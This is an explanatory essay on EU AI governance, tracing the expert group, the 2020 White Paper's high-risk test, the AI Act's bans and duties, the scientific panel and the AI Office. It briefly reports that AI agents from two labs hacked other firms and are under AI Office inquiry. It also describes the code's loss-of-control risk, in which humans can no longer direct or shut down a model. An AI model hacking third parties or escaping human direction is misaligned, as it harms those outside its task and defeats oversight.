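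The ban on citizen scoring came closest to what Metzinger had wanted. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned the practice only for public authorities, but the final Act extends the ban to companies. The legislators did not set an absolute red line on biometrics. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for missing people or victims of trafficking, to prevent an imminent attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

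Negotiators did add other bans. In a letter about the proposal, Commission President von der Leyen (2021) had promised transparency duties for all systems that recognise emotions, and high-risk status for some, including those used in employment and education. The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

Autonomous weapons are the only item that this legislation leaves out. The Commission's proposal already excluded AI used only for military purposes, as slides by Scalzo, a Commission official, show. Defence is largely a matter for the member states, so the omission has more to do with the limits of EU law than with corporate lobbying.

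Most surprisingly, the code, which is tied to binding duties, includes loss of control, a worry that the experts had cut from their voluntary text. It is one of four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement and misalignment with human values among the possible causes. The risk was included despite heavy lobbying. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, argues that large technology companies successfully weakened the code.

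The duties have already faced a first test. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers these incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says formal investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

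### Whether ethics delayed the law

If ethics washing was meant to prevent legislation, it failed. The Guidelines stated that they were no substitute for regulation, and in its Recommendations of June 2019 the group asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" that had replaced the red lines. Von der Leyen promised a law that summer, before taking office, and the Commission proposed one in April 2021. Existing EU law, including data protection law, applied to AI throughout.

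It is harder to rule out that the group's work delayed legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines on time. This gave DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, some extra months. But the Recommendations still appeared in June 2019, so the interruption cannot explain much of the time before the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. Red lines in the Guidelines would not have served as bans in the meantime, because they would have been voluntary too. Their value would have been political. Metzinger believed that Europe had lost a chance to set an example to the world, which is plausible but impossible to test.

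A better-founded complaint is that industry used the process to influence what the law would contain. Pachl, who shared responsibility for the Recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl, called the part on regulation "rather watered-down". Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) connects the expert group with a wider campaign to let companies assess their own high-risk systems. EUobserver notes that the 2021 proposal used only five of the seven requirements, since the Commission judged environmental and social well-being too vague for a legal act. All of this is ordinary lobbying, made easier because companies held nearly half the group's seats. It is not ethics washing in Smuha's strict sense, which requires the specific aim of avoiding binding rules.

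### The scientific panel

The AI Act created a scientific panel with much stricter membership rules than the expert group had. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 to advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose AI. They can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, a power the expert group never had. They also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Two members, Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, had also belonged to the expert group.

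All members of the scientific panel serve in a personal capacity. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), none may work for, or have a contract with, a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. This rule would have excluded the Google and IBM employees who sat in the expert group. Every member must declare jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The Commission also pays members for the tasks it assigns them. The expert group's members received only their expenses, which must have been easier for a large company to accept than for a small charity.

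Companies now advise the Commission through a separate Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). The forum has two chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial members (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also takes industry advice outside the forum. In June 2026 it drew criticism over conflicts of interest when it chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as an adviser on industrial AI (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*).

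Critics worried about the scientific panel's independence well before it existed. In September 2024, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wrote to the Commission that AI companies had spent years funding academics to influence regulators indirectly. The Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts of interest, but ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) insisted that the Commission had to eliminate them. Otherwise, it warned, companies could challenge decisions in court by arguing that the panel was not impartial, as had recently happened in a case about medicines.

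Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the Act, took a more relaxed view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner argued that the best researchers often have research grants from companies or contracts to test companies' models, and that this need not matter if enough panel members have no such ties. The final rules fall between the two positions. They prohibit members from having their own contracts with AI providers, but seem to require only disclosure when a company gives a grant to a member's university. Company funding of members' institutions, which EUobserver had to piece together for the expert group, could therefore recur, but the public could now read about it.

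Zenner was more concerned about nationality. Member states had insisted that the panel include at least one expert from each country where a suitable candidate applied, and that at least four-fifths of its members come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in the most advanced AI, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions that the rules allowed. The Commission's list of members includes at least one national of each of the 27 member states. Eleven experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come from outside the EU and those three countries, one fewer than the rules allowed.

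## High-risk AI: from the 2020 White Paper to the AI Act and the AI Office

In its Recommendations of June 2019, the expert group moved from voluntary ethics to binding duties. According to Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), it wanted policymakers to consider making an assessment of trustworthiness compulsory for AI systems that could have a significant impact on human lives. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also proposed mandatory traceability (records from which an investigator can reconstruct a decision), auditability (access for outside examiners) and oversight before a system goes into use. The group asked governments only to consider these duties, but most reappeared in the Commission's plans for high-risk AI.

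ALLAI, an organisation founded by three members of the group, highlights 15 of the group's more than 100 detailed proposals in its summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. One was to base new regulation on risk and take a precautionary approach to especially risky AI, which would allow restrictions before anyone had proved harm. Others were to ban the mass scoring of individuals and to check existing EU laws for gaps.

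Critics thought the balance was wrong. Access Now's *European Union*, a statement on the Recommendations, welcomed the proposed ban on scoring but objected that the overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use as soon as possible. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, argued that the group failed to acknowledge who holds power over the digital economy's infrastructure.

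In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission President, promised to put forward legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within 100 days of taking office. The new Commission took office on 1 December, according to the European Commission's *A Union that strives for more* (2020). It had a White Paper ready on day 81, but its legislative proposal did not follow until April 2021, almost 17 months after it took office.

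### What the White Paper proposed

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, had two parts. The first, the "ecosystem of excellence", was a programme of investment and promotion that included a leading European research centre, testing sites, master's programmes, help for small companies and a scheme to get hospitals and public administrations to buy AI. Much of it extended the Coordinated Plan. The second, the "ecosystem of trust", outlined a law on AI.

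The Commission argued that existing law applied to AI but did not always suit it. General product safety law covered goods but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. The law focused on risks present when a product went on sale, but an AI system may change afterwards through updates or learning. A person harmed by an opaque system might be unable to prove what had gone wrong. Governments had also begun to act separately. Malta had a voluntary certification system, Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and a German commission had called for five levels of regulation, up to a complete ban. The Commission feared that companies would soon face different rules in each country.

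Its answer was to impose new duties only on high-risk AI, which it defined by two conditions that both had to hold:

- **A risky sector.** The law would contain an exhaustive list of sectors where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. The Commission would review the list periodically.
- **A risky use.** Within such a sector, the particular use also had to be likely to create significant risks. Signs of this included a threat of injury or death, legal effects on a person or company, and effects that people could not reasonably avoid.

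In the Commission's own example, a hospital's appointment scheduling system meets the sector condition but not the use condition, because a fault would normally cause inconvenience rather than injury. Software that diagnoses cancer would meet both, since a missed tumour can kill. A program that ranks job applicants for a clothing retailer would not meet the sector condition, because retail was not among the suggested sectors, even though a rejected applicant may suffer a serious and unfair loss.

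The Commission dealt with that case through an exception, under which AI used in recruitment or in situations affecting workers' rights would count as high-risk in every sector. The same applied to remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of passers-by with a database, and to other intrusive surveillance. The Commission left room for further exceptions for AI that affects consumers.

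The exceptions reveal a weakness in the test. Some uses of AI are dangerous in any sector because of the decisions they support. The Commission used the automatic refusal of a credit card to illustrate its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI, yet it neither suggested finance as a high-risk sector nor included credit among its exceptions. The legislators could have added finance to the list, but they would have had to foresee every such gap.

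### Duties, checks and a voluntary label

High-risk systems would have to meet requirements that the Commission based partly on the Guidelines. Developers would have to train them on data broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid discrimination, and keep records of that data and of how they built and tested each system. They would also have to tell users what the system could do, how accurate it was and under what conditions it worked. The system would have to cope with errors and attacks and give reproducible results.

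The form of human oversight would depend on how the AI was used. For instance, only a person might be allowed to refuse social security benefits, but an AI system could reject a credit card application immediately if a person could review the decision afterwards. Oversight of a driverless car might mean a stop button, or a design that prevents it from driving when fog makes its sensors unreliable.

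Each duty would fall on the company best placed to deal with the risk, wherever it was based. A developer, for example, can correct training data but may have little control over how a customer uses the product. This division of duties addressed the gap that ALTAI left in supply chains.

The White Paper's boldest proposal was a prior conformity assessment, in which high-risk systems would be tested, inspected or certified before going on the market. This could include checks of the algorithm and training data. Independent bodies chosen by the member states could carry out the assessment. If the data proved unsuitable, the developer might have to retrain the system in the EU. Systems that kept learning after release might need repeated assessments.

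For all other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label. A company that chose to use the label would have to meet its requirements, and authorities could enforce them. The label would have given companies a reason to do more than the law required, and given customers more assurance than a questionnaire that companies filled in themselves.

Under the White Paper's proposals, supervision would remain mainly national, with no European regulator for AI. The Commission proposed a framework in which national authorities would exchange information, issue guidance and advise on standards, perhaps with a committee of experts to assist the Commission.

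### The ban that disappeared from the draft

An earlier draft, written in December 2019 and leaked in January, was stricter in two ways. One was a possible ban on companies and authorities using facial recognition in public spaces, lasting perhaps three to five years, while experts worked out how to assess and manage the risks. Stolton noted in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* that the ban could have disrupted German plans to install the technology at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

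The draft also had a lower threshold for high-risk AI. According to Stolton, a system needed to meet only one of the two conditions, so hospital scheduling software would have qualified just because it was used in healthcare. Requiring both conditions kept many harmless systems out of the high-risk category, but it also made the exceptions necessary.

The Commission had dropped the ban by 21 January, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, a Financial Times report, quotes a person close to the discussions as saying that civil rights campaigners liked the idea but the "security community" considered the technology a good tool. Another source said that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the ban. The December draft itself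 had warned that a ban might hamper innovation, so it was probably an option the Commission had raised rather than a settled policy.

In the White Paper, the Commission promised a European debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify biometric identification in public places. It also noted that data protection law already prohibited most processing of biometric data to identify people. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reports a campaigner's reply that the EU should not allow mass surveillance technologies to be deployed before it fully understands their effects.

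### The consultation and its limits

The public could comment on the White Paper until 14 June 2020, almost four weeks later than first planned. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, reports over 1,250 contributions. The Commission's breakdown covers 1,215 of them: 406 from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society, 152 from academic institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. Business outnumbered civil society by about two to one, compared with almost four to one in the expert group.

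According to the Commission's summary, 42% of respondents wanted a new law on AI and another 33% thought existing law might need changes. Only 3% considered current law fully sufficient. Wahl reports that 42.5% favoured limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk uses, while 30.6% were sceptical.

These figures are good evidence that few of the people and organisations following the debate wanted to leave the law unchanged. They are weak evidence of what the European public thought, because respondents were self-selected and a trade association speaking for thousands of companies counted the same as one citizen. Wahl also reports that 90% feared violations of fundamental rights, but respondents were rating how important that concern was, not how likely they thought violations were.

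The answers on high-risk AI are particularly hard to interpret. Someone who opposed limiting duties to high-risk AI might have wanted duties for all AI or objected to the Commission's way of defining risk. In its *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, for instance, the Scottish Government agreed with the types of requirements and considered them relevant to every AI application.

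### Objections from three sides

Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the expert group, criticized the sector test in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They argued that successful applications move from one sector to another, that risks change over time, and that a simple division into high and low risk could become a "Trojan horse" for everything not clearly marked as dangerous. They also thought the Commission was tough on public sectors such as health while leaving private business alone. That last complaint goes too far, given the exception for recruitment, but the movement of applications between sectors is a sound objection to any fixed list of sectors.

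They praised prior conformity assessment as the strongest proposal. They also complained that the Commission had published the White Paper without waiting for the group's final results or sending members a copy, and that they had read about it in the press. They called the group's few ethicists a "fig leaf". The Commission had nevertheless used the Guidelines and the pilot of the assessment list, and in its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal it traced the preparation of the law back to the group's appointment.

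Rights and consumer groups wanted wider rules. *Stakeholders weigh in on EU’s future AI plans* (Stolton, 2020) reports that Access Now called for outright bans on indiscriminate biometric surveillance and the analysis of facial emotions, and for public registers of the AI that governments use. The consumer organisation BEUC wanted the risk-based approach broadened.

Industry focused on the burden of prior checks. The Center for Data Innovation, a research group, called them "onerous and counterproductive", and the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned of slow, bureaucratic approval. The Information Technology Industry Council wanted the definition of high risk to consider a system's complexity and how probable and irreversible the worst harm would be. Like Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, it wanted to look beyond the sector.

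*The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argues that the exceptions undermined legal certainty, because a company outside the listed sectors could not be sure it was exempt from the rules. It also observes that the Commission proposed to burden the sectors where it most wanted AI to spread, such as healthcare and transport. But if distrust keeps hospitals from buying AI, as the Commission believed, regulation could increase sales to them.

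CSER, at Cambridge, took the opposite view of both the test and the checks. Its *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* called the two conditions with exceptions sensible, but argued that self-assessment could not ensure trustworthy AI and that independent testing centres should do the checks. CSER also wanted the rules to cover suppliers of AI components that serve many purposes, a gap that became much more important later.

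### What the AI Act kept

The AI Act replaced the two-part test with two routes into the high-risk category. One is for AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if existing EU law requires an outside body to check the product. Medical devices, lifts and toys are examples. The other is a list of specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. When the Commission amends the list, it must consider factors including how easily people can reverse any harm.

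| Use | White Paper | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling hospital appointments | Not high-risk: risky sector, harmless use | Normally not high-risk, though emergency triage is |
| Diagnosing disease | High-risk: risky sector and risky use | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs outside certification |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk by exception | High-risk as a listed use |
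| Assessing a person's credit | Unclear, since finance was not a suggested sector | High-risk as a listed use |

The 2020 White Paper treated naming a use and regulating it wherever it occurs as an exception. The AI Act made this the normal method. The change answered much of the criticism of the sector test, but a list of uses can go out of date too.

The AI Act also kept the question of whether a particular use is dangerous, but moved it into an exemption. A system on the list is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that files job applications by vacancy could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. The provider decides whether a system qualifies and must document the decision, so companies have more say over what counts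 as high-risk than might be expected given the Commission's hope for clear criteria.

The AI Act kept most of the White Paper's requirements: data quality, records, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. It added a system for managing risks throughout a product's life. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* listed parts of the Guidelines that the 2021 proposal had left out, including privacy, explainability, non-discrimination and environmental well-being. Other EU laws already protect privacy and prohibit discrimination, so those two omissions mattered less than the list suggests. The final Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using many high-risk systems. The expert group had asked for something close to this in June 2019.

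The Act kept less of the independent check. For most listed uses, including recruitment and credit, providers assess their own systems. Outside bodies remain involved with regulated products and some biometric systems. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha, 2021) criticised the proposed Act for giving providers too much discretion and putting "undue faith" in conformity assessment. The criticism still applies to the final Act. Unlike a company filling in ALTAI, a provider that assesses itself wrongly can be fined, but only if an authority discovers the mistake. The Act has no voluntary label and encourages voluntary codes of conduct instead.

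None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay had a practical justification, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. However, job applicants rejected by an AI system in 2026 still lack the protection that the Commission outlined in early 2020.

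### From national cooperation to the AI Office

The Commission's 2021 proposal stayed close to its original idea of governance. National authorities would enforce the law, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board would bring their representatives together. That arrangement remains in place for most high-risk systems.

The White Paper and the proposed AI Act classified AI by its intended use, a method that did not fit general-purpose models. A model that can write computer code, summarise medical records and screen job applications has no single use to classify. A few companies supplied such models to the whole EU, and 27 national authorities would each have had to find specialists capable of examining them. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the legislators added rules for the models themselves. The European Parliament had wanted an AI Office with its own legal personality, but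 in the political agreement of December 2023, negotiators placed the office inside the Commission and put it in charge of these models.

The Commission established the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before Parliament had voted on the final Act. The decision made it part of DG CONNECT rather than a separate agency, so it had no independent management or legal identity. This allowed the Commission to build on existing staff. The core staff came from DG CONNECT's directorate for AI and digital industry, whose director, Lucilla Sioli, became head of the office.

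In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would have five units: excellence in AI and robotics, regulation and compliance, AI safety, innovation and policy coordination, and AI for societal good. The units were set up on 16 June. The Commission planned to employ more than 140 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers and economists. Work on the White Paper's two ecosystems came under one director, with some officials promoting AI and others supervising it.

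The office's work on general-purpose models goes well beyond the guidance and information exchange that the Commission envisaged in 2020. All providers of these models must document them and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of sector or use. Through the office, the Commission can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.
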